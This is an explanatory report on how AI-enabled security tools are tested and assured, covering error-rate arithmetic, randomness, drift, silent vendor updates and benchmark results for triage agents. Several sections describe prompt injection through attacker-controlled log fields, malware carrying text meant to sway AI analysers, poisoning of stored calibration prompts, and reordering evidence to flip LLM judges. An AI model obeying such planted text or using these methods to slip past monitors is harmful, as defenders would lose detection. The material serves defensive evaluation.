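# Adversarial testing and independent assurance of AI-enabled security tools

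## What are AI-enabled security tools, and what counts as assurance?

An AI-enabled security tool is a product that uses machine learning or a language model to look for, detect, analyse or block cyberattacks. Some of these products score files for signs of malicious code, as antivirus software has long done. Others do work that human analysts used to do, such as reading alerts and deciding which ones matter. Assurance is evidence, and a judgement based on it, that a system does what someone claims it does under stated conditions.

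Assurance is harder to get in security than in most uses of AI because attackers study defences and change their methods. Good results against last year's attacks may not carry over to an attacker who knows the tool is there. Buyers also often have little to go on beyond the vendor's own figures. Anyone who relies on such a tool therefore needs evidence that it works against someone trying to defeat it, and a reason to trust whoever provides that evidence.

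### Five kinds of tool

| Tool | What it reads | What it decides | What it can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malware classifier | The structure and contents of a file | Whether the file is malicious | Block or quarantine the file |
| Triage model | An alert and the logs around it | Whether a human should see the alert | Search logs, write summaries, close alerts |
| AI firewall | Text going into or out of another AI system | Whether the text is an attack or a leak | Block or alter the text |
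| Automated penetration tester | Replies from the systems it probes | Which weakness to try next | Send hostile traffic, run attack code |
| Response agent | Alerts, logs and the state of affected machines | How to contain an attack | Disconnect machines, disable accounts, run commands |

A malware classifier converts a file into a list of numbers. A model trained on labeled files turns those numbers into a score, and the tool blocks any file that scores above a threshold set by the maker or the customer. *EMBER2024* (2025), a public research dataset, supplies data and labels for more than 3.2 million malicious and harmless files in six formats. The detection model released with it caught 94.48% of the malicious files in the test set at a threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones, according to *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (2026). The dataset also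 has a "challenge" set of 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product on VirusTotal, a website that runs uploaded files through many scanners, initially missed. The model did substantially worse on those files, so the 94% figure applies only to the test set it was measured on.

Security operations centres, the teams that monitor an organisation's networks, use triage models to help sort alerts. They receive more alerts than they can read, and *Towards Agentic Investigation of Security Alerts* (2026) links the resulting fatigue to staff turnover and overlooked incidents. In tier-1 triage, the first stage of the work, each alert is either closed or escalated. Early language-model products answered analysts' questions, while newer ones investigate alerts themselves. In ALERT-BENCH, a test environment from *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026), an agent starts with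 a single alert and must search a live log system for evidence before deciding. Closing an alert changes nothing on the network, but a human may then never review it.

Evidence that such models help can be very thin. *A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) compared a language model with fixed rules on six synthetic alerts. The model caught every real attack and the rules caught 75%, with no false alarms from either. For the rules to score exactly 75%, four of the six alerts must have been real attacks, so the rules missed just one. The prototype did have a sensible safeguard, a separate layer that restricted the agent to read-only actions and logged each decision.

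An AI firewall guards another AI system, for example by screening what customers type into a bank's chatbot. An automated penetration tester attacks its owner's systems, with permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does. It has to send real traffic and sometimes run real attack code, so its mistakes can break systems.

Response agents realise an old ambition. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (1999) notes that researchers in the late 1980s already wanted detection systems that people could trust to respond to intrusions unsupervised. Errors can do more harm when a tool can act, because an attacker who fools an agent may get it to run a malicious file that a fooled classifier would only have let through. Boyan Milanov and Heidy Khlaaf demonstrated an attack that turns popular agents from Anthropic and OpenAI against their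 users while the agents are doing defensive work, in research introduced by AI Now Institute's *Double Agents* (2026).

### Measuring errors

A detection tool can make two kinds of error. A false positive is a harmless event that the tool flags as an attack, and a false negative is an attack that it misses. Three rates are used to measure these errors. Recall is the share of real attacks that the tool finds. The false-positive rate is the share of harmless events that it flags. Precision is the share of its alerts that are real attacks, and it is the rate analysts experience in their daily work.

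Suppose a company logs a million events a day, ten of them malicious, and buys a detector with 99% recall and a false-positive rate of 0.1%. On an average day, the detector flags 9.9 of the ten attacks and about 1,000 of the 999,990 harmless events. Its precision is 9.9 divided by 1,009.9, or roughly 1%. At five minutes each, reviewing the false alerts would take about 83 hours of work a day.

The tool's accuracy (the share of all events it labels correctly) is 99.9%. A tool that never raised an alert would score 99.999%. When attacks are rare, a buyer can therefore learn almost nothing from a high accuracy figure. The survey *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026) lists an alert-triage system with 93.6% detection accuracy and a scam-website detector with 96.94%. A buyer cannot estimate how many false alerts to expect from either figure without knowing the share of attacks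 in the test data.

Overlooking how rare attacks are is the base-rate fallacy. The general relation comes from Bayes' theorem, where the base rate is the share of events that are attacks:

precision = (base rate × recall) ÷ (base rate × recall + (1 − base rate) × false-positive rate)

When the base rate is tiny, precision depends far more on the false-positive rate than on recall. Raising recall from 99% to 100% in the example leaves precision at about 1%, but cutting the false-positive rate a hundredfold, to one in 100,000, raises it to about 50%. Axelsson worked through a similar case with a million log records a day and two intrusions, each leaving traces in ten records. Even with perfect recall, only about 2% of alarms would be genuine at a false-positive rate of one in 1,000. At one in 100,000 the share would rise to two thirds, though Axelsson doubted that detectors could reach so low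 a rate while still catching most intrusions. He also expected that the person on duty would learn to ignore all alarms if most were false. More than twenty years later, *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity* (2022) found that the field still had no clear idea of what counts as a low false-alarm rate.

This arithmetic is also why triage models are appealing. If a model reviewed the alerts from the detector in the example, escalating 95% of the real attacks and closing 95% of the false alerts, analysts would see about 60 alerts a day instead of 1,010, and one in six would be real. However, the model would also close an alert for a real attack every other day.

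Recall can also mislead, because it depends on which attacks the tester happened to collect. In *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security*, Arp, Quiring and colleagues (2020) reviewed 30 papers from leading security conferences and found that more than half used unsuitable performance measures, at least in part. They also trained a well-known type of Android malware classifier on two datasets containing the same 10,000 harmless apps from Google's app store. The malicious apps came from Chinese app stores in one dataset and from Google's store in the other. Recall was 96.4% on the mixed-store data but 84.6% when all the apps came from Google's store, while accuracy fell only from 99.4% to 98.0%. The classifier had partly learned to identify the store an app came from, and the web address of Google's store was among the five features that most strongly marked an app as harmless.

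An average over past attacks also treats attacks as random, but an attacker who finds one method in the missed 1% can use it repeatedly. Arp and colleagues recommend that evaluators in most cases assume an adaptive adversary, who targets the particular system and searches for its weak points.

### Prompt injection, and evidence that the attacker wrote

What an attacker can do depends on the kind of model. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST, separates predictive AI, such as classifiers, from generative AI, such as language models. The typical attack on a classifier is evasion, where the attacker alters a malicious file until the model scores it as harmless. Language models are open to prompt injection, where the attacker puts text into the model's input to change what the model does. The injection is direct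 when the attacker types the text to the model, and indirect when the attacker plants it in a document, web page or log that the model processes later.

Prompt injection works because a language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article by David C from the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, compares it with SQL injection, an older attack in which a visitor types a database command into a web form and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent SQL injection completely by marking the visitor's text as data, so the database never runs it. A language model has no equivalent marking. It predicts the next piece of text from all the text so far, so a hidden line in a job application can sway a recruitment model just as the recruiter's own instructions do. The article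 calls such models "inherently confusable" and warns that the problem may never be eliminated.

AI-enabled security tools are unusually exposed to manipulation because attackers write so much of their input. *Poisoning the Watchtower* (Pandey and Bhujang, 2026) points out that anyone who sends a request to a public website chooses several of the fields the site logs, including the address requested, the reported browser name and any username tried. An attacker can therefore use the same request to attempt an intrusion and send a message to a model that reads the logs, without a password or access to the logging system. Reaching a model that reads web pages takes the extra step of planting text where the model will find it. Depending on the model's task, a successful message could make it label the attack benign, leave it out of a summary or advise doing nothing.

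Malware authors have begun to try this. Check Point's *AI Evasion* describes a sample that an anonymous user uploaded to VirusTotal in June 2025, containing text meant to persuade an AI analyser that the file was harmless. The attempt failed, and Check Point says it was the first documented case. SentinelLABS's *macOS.Gaslight* (2026) describes Mac malware, which its analysts tie to North Korea with high confidence, containing 38 fake system messages about errors and failures, apparently to make an AI triage tool abandon its analysis. The security company ESET found a script from a Russia-aligned group that contained a decoy request for dangerous information, which language models tend to refuse. The decoy has no effect when the script runs, but a model that refuses the request may never reach the malicious code further down.

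SentinelLABS and ESET infer the purpose from the text, and neither reports that the trick defeated any product. The cases show that attackers now expect defenders to use language models. They also show that a tool can fail by giving no verdict. ESET therefore advises that missing output should trigger further checks and that no single language model should decide alone that code is safe.

AI firewalls are partly meant to catch prompt injection, but David C is sceptical of strong claims that they can. A filter that blocks known phrases will miss the endless possible rewordings, and buyers should beware of any product whose maker says it can "stop" the attack. He puts more weight on limits that do not depend on a model's judgement. He quotes a rule that a model processing someone's text should have only that person's privileges. Taken literally, this rule would bar a response agent that can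 disable accounts from reading raw attack logs, although doing both is much of what such agents are for.

### Kinds of test, and who runs them

A hospital that wants to know whether a model for triaging security alerts is safe to use could test it in several ways. In a benchmark, testers would run the model on a fixed set of alerts with known answers and count the errors. This makes products easy to compare, but the attacks in the set do not adapt to the defence. In red teaming, people, sometimes with automated help, would act as an adversary, trying to defeat the model and changing tactics after each failure. In a penetration test, testers would look for ways to break into the hospital's systems, including the servers and accounts around the model.

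Other forms of assurance rely more on documents and institutions. An auditor checks the maker's records and practices against set criteria, such as whether it retests after every update. Certification is a formal statement by a certifier that a product or an organisation meets a standard. In accreditation, an authorised body recognises that a laboratory or certifier is competent, but does not judge the products the laboratory later tests.

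People use these terms loosely, especially "AI red teaming". The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, held a workshop on AI testing in December 2024. Participants generally agreed that red teaming involves adversarial methods and that no best practices existed for it (CSET, 2025). However, some people apply the term to safety testing in which nobody plays an adversary, and others use it for capability elicitation, which means finding out what a model can do.

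*AI Red Teaming*, written by Spring and Bawa for the US cybersecurity agency CISA, defines the practice as third-party safety and security evaluation of AI systems. That definition excludes a maker's own attack team but might include an outside laboratory that tests only reliability. *AI security testing*, a guide from the software-security community OWASP AI Exchange, treats simulated attacks on a model as one part of red teaming and distinguishes them from ordinary penetration testing and checks of normal performance. It also asks testers to report how often an attack succeeds instead of a single pass or fail, because the same model can respond differently to the same input.

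A buyer learns little from a maker's statement that it has red-teamed a product without knowing who attacked it, with what access and for how long. CSET warns against treating even a good exercise as a guarantee. Red teaming can prove that a weakness exists but not that none does, and its result describes only one version under particular conditions.

A test's findings also depend heavily on the threat model, which describes the system, its possible weaknesses and the circumstances in which they matter. CSET gives the example of a bank that hires a team to break into its vault. If the bank gives the team lockpicks and rope, it learns about its doors and walls, but little about whether a stranger could talk an employee into opening the vault.

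Software for AI red teaming has threat models built in. CSET examined 23 such tools. Eighteen could run tests directly, and five only helped testers prepare. Some tools, such as Nvidia's Garak, work like benchmarks. Garak comes with ready-made tests centred on prompt injection. Others, such as the UK AI Security Institute's Inspect, are test harnesses, which run and record tests that users must design themselves. More than half the tools used an AI model to judge whether an attack had succeeded, but CSET found nothing in their documentation about how reliable those judgements were. No tool explicitly provided for human scoring.

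Who runs a test matters as much as how it is run. The maker knows the product best and can test it before release, but it also chooses which results to publish. The hospital can test on its own alerts, and so at its own base rate, but few hospitals employ people who can imitate a capable attacker. A third party can bring that skill and compare rival products. A test is independent only if the tester neither makes nor sells the product and the maker has no control over the result. A test by an outside laboratory is therefore not independent if the laboratory's client can withhold an unfavourable report.

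## Why can one tool give different answers on different days?

Even an honest test result holds only for the version and conditions tested. A customer who submits the same alert a month later may get a different verdict for any of four reasons. Language models are somewhat random, partly by design and partly because of how servers do arithmetic. They also react to details that should not matter, such as the order in which evidence appears. Software and attacks change, so an unchanged tool receives unfamiliar inputs. And vendors change their products, often without telling anyone.

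The buyer of a triage model built on a language model has to worry about all four problems, but a malware classifier built from decision trees gives the same file the same score every time, so its buyer mainly has to worry about new files and new versions.

### Randomness in the model and on the server

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score z for every token it knows, and the software turns the scores into probabilities:

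P(i) = exp(zᵢ ÷ T) ÷ Σⱼ exp(zⱼ ÷ T)

The software then draws a token at random using these probabilities. T is a setting called the temperature, and a lower temperature favours the top-scoring token more strongly. Suppose a triage model scores "escalate" at 2 and "close" at 1, and no other token has a realistic chance. It would close the alert 27% of the time at a temperature of 1, but less than 1% of the time at 0.2.

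Testers who want repeatable results often set the temperature to zero, which makes the software always choose the highest-scoring token. The output can still vary because computers round numbers, so the order of addition affects the total. For example, (0.1 + 10²⁰) − 10²⁰ gives 0 because the 0.1 is lost in rounding, but 0.1 + (10²⁰ − 10²⁰) gives 0.1. Servers process many customers' requests in batches, and as *LLM-42* (2026) explains, the order of addition depends on the size of the batch. The same request can therefore produce slightly different token scores depending on how busy the server is. According to *How Much Determinism Can Fine-Tuning Buy?* (2026), differences in the last digit can change which token is chosen when the top two are almost tied.

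This explanation became widely known through Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*. The lab repeated one large matrix multiplication 1,000 times on a graphics chip and got identical results, although many engineers had blamed the chips' parallel calculations for the variation. According to a forum summary of the post, under the same title, 1,000 identical requests produced 80 different answers, but only one with software that keeps the order of addition fixed. That software was slower, taking 42 seconds instead of 26 in a timing test.

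*Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* found that rounding differences in a reasoning model's first few tokens can change its chain of reasoning and its answer. Agents can diverge more because their early actions affect what they find later. A triage agent that words its first log search differently will get different records, and a penetration-testing agent that probes a different machine first may never reach the same weakness.

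This variation can be large in commercial services. Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, repeated 400 attack tests without changing anything. The outcome changed in 13.8% of cases for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash and in 8.1% for Gemini 4 Argon.

### Details that should not matter

In that study, published in November 2026, Bounite and Iklassov mainly examine what they call content-free state, meaning details of a test run that carry no information about the agent, the attack or the defence. To isolate these details, they first had to remove the randomness described above. They ran seven openly available models on their own servers, one request at a time and at temperature zero, and checked that repeated runs gave identical results.

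The researchers used Agent Security Bench, a public benchmark. In each of its 400 cases, an agent such as a simulated financial analyst gets a task, two harmless tools and one attacker's tool whose description contains a prompt injection. The attack succeeds if the agent uses the attacker's tool. The researchers then changed only the hash seed. The programming language Python normally picks this number at random when it starts and uses it to order some collections of data. The benchmark keeps its tool list in such a collection, so the seed determines the order in which the agent reads its tools.

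Changing the seed altered up to 17% of the outcomes for the most sensitive agent, Llama-3.1-8B. The attack success rate changed by at most 5 percentage points for any agent, because most of the altered outcomes cancelled out. Gemma-3-27B, for example, had a success rate of 8.2% under two different seeds even though 7% of its individual outcomes differed. Differences in the order of the tools explained all of these changes. In the 5,439 comparisons where two seeds produced the same order, the outcome never changed.

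Fixing the order of the tools makes results repeatable but not necessarily representative. When the researchers sorted the tools by name, attacks on Llama-3.1-8B succeeded in 193 of the 400 cases. When they reversed the list, 118 succeeded. The names of attackers' tools in the benchmark started with capital letters, which computers sort first, and some agents favour the first tool on a list.

A swing of 5 points is large compared with the effects reported for defences. The original paper on the benchmark gives 39 measured effects for three defences that change the prompt, each as a single number with no estimate of variation. Their median size is 2.75 points, and 32 of the 39 are no larger than 5 points. Because the original paper tested different models, the comparison does not show that any particular effect is spurious, but it does show that a reader cannot tell from a single run whether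 one is.

One of the three defences repeats the agent's task after every tool result. It appeared to cut the attack success rate on Llama-3.1-8B by 4.5 points under one seed and by 1.8 under another. In a test designed in advance, Bounite and Iklassov then ran the agent with and without the defence under eight new random orderings. The attack success rate was lower with the defence every time, by 4.8 points on average. It took these 16 runs to be confident that the defence helped this agent.

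The study also found misleading successes. In four runs, the server rejected every request because of a formatting problem, and the benchmark recorded an attack success rate of 0%, as if the agent had blocked every attack. Another defence, a warning placed around the task, cut the attack success rate against one agent by about 25 percentage points, but in 69% of the attacks that it stopped, the agent had done nothing.

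Seven language models acting as judges were also sensitive to the order of evidence. Each judge read a policy, a conversation and an agent's proposed action, then decided whether the agent could take that action. The researchers showed each judge 98 proposals several times, changing only the order of the evidence. Six judges changed their decision on between 17% and 91% of the proposals, and the seventh, Gemini 3.8 Flash, did so on 7%. Repeating the evidence in the same order changed at most a few decisions. The changes were often serious. The judges could refer a proposal to a human, but whenever either of the two steadiest open models was inconsistent, it had allowed the action under one order and blocked it under another.

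The proposals had no agreed right answers, so these figures measure consistency, not accuracy. The most consistent judge was also the only proprietary one. Stronger models may have less of this problem, but a single model is weak evidence.

### Drift in software and attacks

Drift is a change over time in the data a tool processes. It alters the tool's error rates even if the tool stays the same. Malware authors write new programs and rework old ones to escape detection. Harmless software also changes, which can increase false positives.

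Researchers can easily miss drift by dividing a collection of files at random into a training set and a test set. The training set will then contain close relatives of the test files, including some that appeared later. No real product has that advantage. TESSERACT, a 2019 study by Pendlebury and colleagues, is the origin of the standard remedy, time-ordered evaluation. It showed that unrealistic choices of this kind had inflated the results of Android malware classifiers, as *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) recounts. *DRMD* (2025) sets out its three rules:

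- Every training file must be older than every test file.
- All the files in a test must come from the same period. Otherwise, a classifier could score well by recognising a file's age, much as the Android classifier that Arp and colleagues trained had learned to recognise app stores.
- The share of malware in the test must match the share in the real world, because precision depends on it.

TESSERACT also introduced a way to summarise performance over time. The tester divides the test files into N successive periods, measures performance P in each, and takes the average height of the line joining the results:

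AUT = 1 ÷ (N − 1) × Σ [P(k) + P(k + 1)] ÷ 2, for k from 1 to N − 1

*AsmRAG* (2026) measured F1 scores, which combine precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, in four successive periods from June 2023 to December 2024. A classifier using the features of EMBER, the predecessor of EMBER2024, scored 0.948, 0.936, 0.922 and 0.905. Its AUT is therefore 0.928, but a buyer at the end of 2024 should have cared more about the latest score of 0.905 and the downward trend. The paper's proposed method, which compares a file's code with that of known malware, lost only 1.7 percentage points over the same periods.

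Classifiers can stay accurate for a few weeks after training. *EMBER2024* trained a model on 52 weeks of files and tested it on files from the next 12 weeks, and the model separated malicious from harmless files almost perfectly overall. A smaller test used only malware from families absent from the training data, 2,709 files from 75 families. The model's score on a measure combining precision and recall across all thresholds fell from 0.997 on the full test to 0.899 on the smaller one. However, malware made up half of the files in the full test and less than 1% in the smaller one, which would have lowered precision even if the new families had been no harder to detect.

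Over several years, the choice of model matters more. *EXE-Bench* (Ponte, Gibert and colleagues, 2026) trained 30 Windows malware detectors on the same data and tested them on files collected five years later, in successive four-month windows. Detectors that used features chosen by experts performed best. Most of the neural networks that learned directly from a file's bytes did well only immediately after deployment. Because AUT weights all periods equally, Ponte and colleagues also changed how they averaged results over time, giving more weight to periods with more files.

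Time-ordered tests depend on accurate dates, which are hard to get. Windows programs carry a timestamp meant to record when they were built, but Raff and Kapoor (2026), in *Trouble With Time*, found it unreliable about as often in harmless files as in malicious ones. Researchers therefore mostly use the date someone first uploaded a file to VirusTotal, though the file may have circulated for months before that. Raff and Kapoor trained models to estimate this date from a file's contents, but the typical error was a large part of the dataset's 64-week span. Some of the "future" malware in a careful test may therefore be older than the training data.

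### Updates by the vendor

Many security products rely on a language model that another company runs. That company can change the model, its standing instructions, the content filters or the rules that decide which model handles a request. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models. Five documented a way to pin a version, which means requesting the same fixed snapshot of the model each time. None gave outsiders a way to verify that the model answering their requests was the one in the published safety tests. DeepSeek kept one model name for 19 months while releasing ten versions under it.

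Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, tried to measure how often such changes happen. For more than four months, they sent the single letter "x" every hour to 189 model services from ten providers and recorded the probabilities of the first token in the reply. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 of the services, a rate of a little under one per service per year. They found none on the 19 OpenAI services. The researchers could not confirm the changes or tell a new model from new hardware. Two of the providers they asked replied without giving details, though one said it made changes regularly. The researchers counted only very large shifts, so they may have missed smaller ones.

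Updating the language model that a security tool relies on can break the tool even if the model itself gets no worse. Shire and Kim (2026), in *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, studied a small classifier that reads a language model's internal calculations and flags harmful prompts. They set its threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then updated the language model without changing the classifier or threshold. In the worst case, the false-positive rate rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. For a company with 10,000 harmless prompts a day, that would be an increase from about 100 false alarms a day to about 1,500.

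After the update, the classifier still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones almost as well as before, but its scores had shifted, so many harmless prompts now scored above the old threshold. A vendor that checks only the ranking, as standard benchmarks do, would not have noticed the shift. The false-positive rate at least doubled in 10 of the 18 comparisons, fell by half or more in one, and stayed between half and double its earlier value in the other seven.

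Updates often improve a tool. *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear* (Ming, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI firewall from the Chinese security company Sangfor that went through six rounds of updates. An automated system retrained it for each new threat in 16 to 24 hours and handled 14 of 15 new threats in two months without engineers having to take over. Customers presumably benefited, but a laboratory's report on the original version would soon have covered software that no one was using.

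### How much do 100 clean runs prove?

Suppose a tester attacks a tool 100 times and every attack fails. If each attack has a chance p of succeeding, the probability of seeing no successes in n attempts is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5% gives the highest success rate that is still compatible with the result at 95% confidence:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If none of 100 attempts succeeds, the upper limit on the attack success rate is 2.95%, so roughly one attack in 34 could still succeed. For n attempts without a success, the limit is approximately 3 ÷ n. Lowering it to 1% takes 299 attempts without a success, and lowering it to 0.1% takes 2,995. A single success in 100 attempts raises the limit to about 4.7%.

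The usual textbook formula for a confidence interval gives the wrong answer here, because after 100 failures its range is 0% to 0%. For pass-or-fail results, Ortin (2026), in *SafeLLM4SE*, recommends the Wilson interval instead, which gives an upper limit of 3.7% in this case. (This is slightly higher because the interval also allows for error in the other direction.) Ortin also advises testers to keep going until the interval is narrow enough for their purpose or the budget runs out, instead of choosing a round number of runs.

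The calculation assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble what the tool will face in use. Running one attack 100 times shows only how the tool responds to that attack. Shared settings can also make results less independent than they look. When Bounite and Iklassov used a single seed for a whole run, the variance of the attack success rate was 1.7 times what independent cases would have produced.

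A more serious problem, as with recall, is that attackers do not choose their inputs at random. If a filter misses one in every 1,000 possible wordings of an attack, a tester who tries 100 random wordings has a 90% chance of finding no misses. But the 0.1% failure rate is irrelevant to an attacker who has found a wording that works, because they can keep using it.

Repeated attempts help attackers even if they cannot reuse a successful one. If each attempt had a 2.95% chance of working, an attacker with 100 independent attempts would succeed at least once with 95% probability. A tool could therefore pass 100 tests without a failure and still be one that an attacker with 100 attempts would very probably defeat.

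In their main experiment, Bounite and Iklassov gave six judges the same evidence in different orders. Of the proposals that a judge did not allow in the standard order, it allowed between 71% and 86%, depending on the judge, in at least one of eight or ten random orders. Whoever submits a request to such a judge usually decides how to arrange the evidence, and needs only one order that works. A deliberate search could find more such orders than random sampling did.

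### Which remedies address which cause?

| Remedy | What it addresses | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated runs | Randomness, and irrelevant details if the tester varies them | Drift, later updates, inputs chosen by an attacker |
| Pinned versions | Changes to the model | Drift, and changes to the filters or servers around the model |
| Held-out data sources | Reliance on irrelevant traces of where data came from, and some drift | Randomness and updates |
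| Retesting after each change | Known updates, and drift if the test includes recent data | Updates that nobody announces |
| Monitoring alert rates | Drift and silent updates that change the number of alerts | Most losses of recall when attacks are rare |

Repeated runs are most useful when the tester shuffles whatever should not affect the answer. Shuffling can also work in a live product. Bounite and Iklassov simulated a system that shows a judge the evidence in three random orders and acts only if all three decisions agree. Two of these three-order checks on the same proposal contradicted each other at most 2% of the time, compared with 3% to 47% for single decisions. However, the system reached no decision on 5% to 11% of proposals with the three steadiest judges, and on 38% to 65% with the others. Those undecided proposals would go to a human or be refused.

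Pinning a version protects the customer from unexpected changes but also blocks improvements. This drawback is specific to security, where a pinned malware classifier gradually gets worse at detecting current malware. For a tool like Sangfor's firewall, frequent retesting is more realistic than refusing updates.

Held-out data sources are collections the developer did not use in training, such as apps from a different store or logs from a different company. Testing on them can reveal shortcuts that testing on a random split would miss. The customer's own recent alerts are a good choice, provided someone has established which ones were real attacks.

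*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that customers treat a new model version like any other software update and block it automatically if it fails their own tests. As a simple first step, *RADE* (2026) suggests running the old and new versions on the same requests and measuring how often the outcome changes. The tester can then examine the cases that changed, which are not necessarily failures. *Persona Guardrail* (2026) requires an update to pass on three separate sets of data: clear-cut examples, attacks and difficult cases, and samples of live traffic. If performance drops after release, the previous version goes back into service.

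Sometimes the repair is easy. Shire and Kim brought the false-positive rate back to its target by running stored harmless prompts through the updated model and resetting the threshold, without any new labels. But the stored prompts need to be protected from tampering. When Shire and Kim replaced 10 of 1,000 stored prompts with carefully chosen harmful ones and reset the threshold, the tool caught fewer than 2% of harmful prompts.

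Customers can also watch for silent updates directly. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that uses prompts for which a model's top two tokens are almost equally likely, so even a small change to the model affects which one appears. The method needs only the model's text output and costs about a thirtieth as much as earlier ones. *Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (Kalný, Jureček and Stamp, 2026) tests a way to detect drift by comparing the rules learned by classifiers trained on successive periods of EMBER2024. Only one of the versions tested gave a signal that rose with the loss of accuracy for every pair of malware families, so the approach is not yet dependable.

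Monitoring alert rates takes little effort and would quickly reveal a jump in false positives like the one Shire and Kim measured, but it is much worse at revealing missed attacks. The company in the earlier example has a million events, ten attacks and about 1,010 alerts a day. If its detector stopped catching attacks altogether, the daily total would fall by about ten alerts, and chance alone typically moves it by about 30. The company would do better to send known attacks through the detector regularly and check that it still catches them. Shire and Kim found that an attacker who controlled a model update could reduce detection of one category of harmful prompt without setting off either of two checks that needed no new labels. Testing with known harmful prompts from every category revealed the loss each time, although the researchers added that check only after seeing the attack succeed.

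## How often do these tools miss attacks, and can attackers make them miss more?

In an experiment published in October 2026, five common ways of using a language model for triage missed between 40% and 70% of attack alerts, although nobody was trying to fool the model. Attackers can make a model miss more. Ordering it to ignore an attack rarely works, but giving it a plausible innocent explanation often does. Better designs miss far fewer attacks, though mostly in tests on the same kind of data used to develop them.

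### Misses when nobody targets the AI

*From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* used ALERT-BENCH to compare five common ways of organising a triage agent. Each agent investigated the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a recorded four-day attack. All five ran on GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The best design dismissed 40.4% of the attack alerts and the worst dismissed 70.2%.

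The simplest design, an agent that makes up to three searches and then answers, performed best. Designs that searched more, took a vote or checked their own work did worse, and one of them processed more than six times as much text per alert. When reviewing its own verdicts, one design corrected 16 wrong ones but overturned 79 right ones, and another corrected 25 but overturned 132.

Many misses came after searches that found nothing. When none of an agent's searches returned any records, four of the five designs dismissed at least 88% of the attack alerts. The agents treated an empty result as a sign that nothing had happened, but it may only mean that the agent looked at the wrong machine or the wrong hour.

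The researchers then built a design that makes it harder to close an alert. One agent proposes a verdict, a second challenges it without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a third decides or asks for more evidence. This design missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts, compared with 8.5% to 14.0% for the other designs. However, the researchers developed it after studying failures on the same alerts, so some of the gain may not carry over to other alerts. The attack alerts were also easy to separate in hindsight. Two web-server rules produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and no harmless ones, so escalating only the alerts from those rules would have missed 2.2% of the attack alerts.

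Hunting for an attack without an alert to start from is harder. Chona, Kozlov and Kumar (*Cyber Defense Benchmark*, 2026) gave five models databases of 75,000 to 135,000 Windows log records and asked them to find the malicious events. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, correctly flagged 3.8% of the malicious events on average. To pass the benchmark, a model must flag at least half of the malicious events in every category of attacker behaviour. Opus 4.6 reached that level in 5 of 13 categories, and the other four models reached it in none.

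That 3.8% depends heavily on how the testers count. Simbian, the security vendor that developed the benchmark, says in an announcement carried by TechIntelPro that the same model found 46% of the evidence per category on average. The two figures can both be right if the model did well in categories with few events, because the average gives a category with ten events the same weight as one with thousands. Simbian also sells security products, so it benefits if general-purpose models do badly on their own. Models have improved since Opus 4.6, and a current one could score much higher.

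Some agents find evidence of an attack but leave it out of their reports. *APTInvestBench* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested eleven models on 370 investigations under seven logging conditions. The models retrieved enough evidence to establish 44.3% of the attack actions that the logs could reveal, but the citations in their final reports supported only 25.0%. An analyst checking a report would have had to redo much of the search.

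Log formats can cause a similar loss. In *ARENA*, Barbieri, Ferraz and colleagues (2026) rendered one small ransomware attack in three log formats and ran two rule-based agents on each. Both agents detected all five stages of the attack in every format. But one format recorded a program and its network connection in separate rows, and there one agent could not identify the program responsible for two of the stages. A response agent with that weakness would detect the attack without being able to identify what to shut down.

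High recall is easy to get if false positives do not matter. In *Toward Autonomous SOC Operations* (2026), Qwen3-Next-80B found 95.8% of critical threats but also flagged 77.6% of everything else. Three models voting together found 70.8% of critical threats and flagged 12.0% of everything else. A recall figure therefore needs a false-positive rate beside it, and preferably the number of false alerts the analysts can handle.

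### A simulation that counts lost attacks

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (Canale, 2026) follows attacks from the first log entry to the analyst's queue. Canale built a simulated company modelled on Google's public descriptions of its own systems. It has 200 employees, 35 log sources and about 415,000 events a day. Canale wrote 26 types of attack, along with harmless activity that resembles them, such as an engineer using emergency access during a real outage.

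Detectors in the simulation turn events into signals, and each signal raises the risk score of the person, device or service it concerns. If the current risk is r and the new signal has weight w, the new risk is:

1 − (1 − r) × (1 − w)

Two signals of weight 0.5 about the same laptop would give it a risk of 0.75, which is enough for an alert. Signals get less weight if they come from rules that fire often, and the risk fades over several hours. A language model then reads the alert, up to 25 of the events behind it and some background, such as whether an employee is on call. It labels the activity malicious, benign or in need of review, and a benign label with high enough confidence closes the alert.

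In the main triage experiment, the detectors found 39 of 73 attacks before any language model was involved. Canale also planted commands to the model in 10% of the fields an attacker could write to, although a separate test described below suggests they had little effect. An attack counts as lost if the model leaves no open alert about it.

| Set-up | False positives per day | Detected attacks lost (of 39) |
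|---|---|---|
| No language model | 32.7 | 0 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 2.7 | 17 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, with limits on what it may close | 7.3 | 11 |
| Gemini 4 | 3.3 | 12 |
| Gemini 4, with rare and severe signals sent straight to analysts | 2.0 | 9 |
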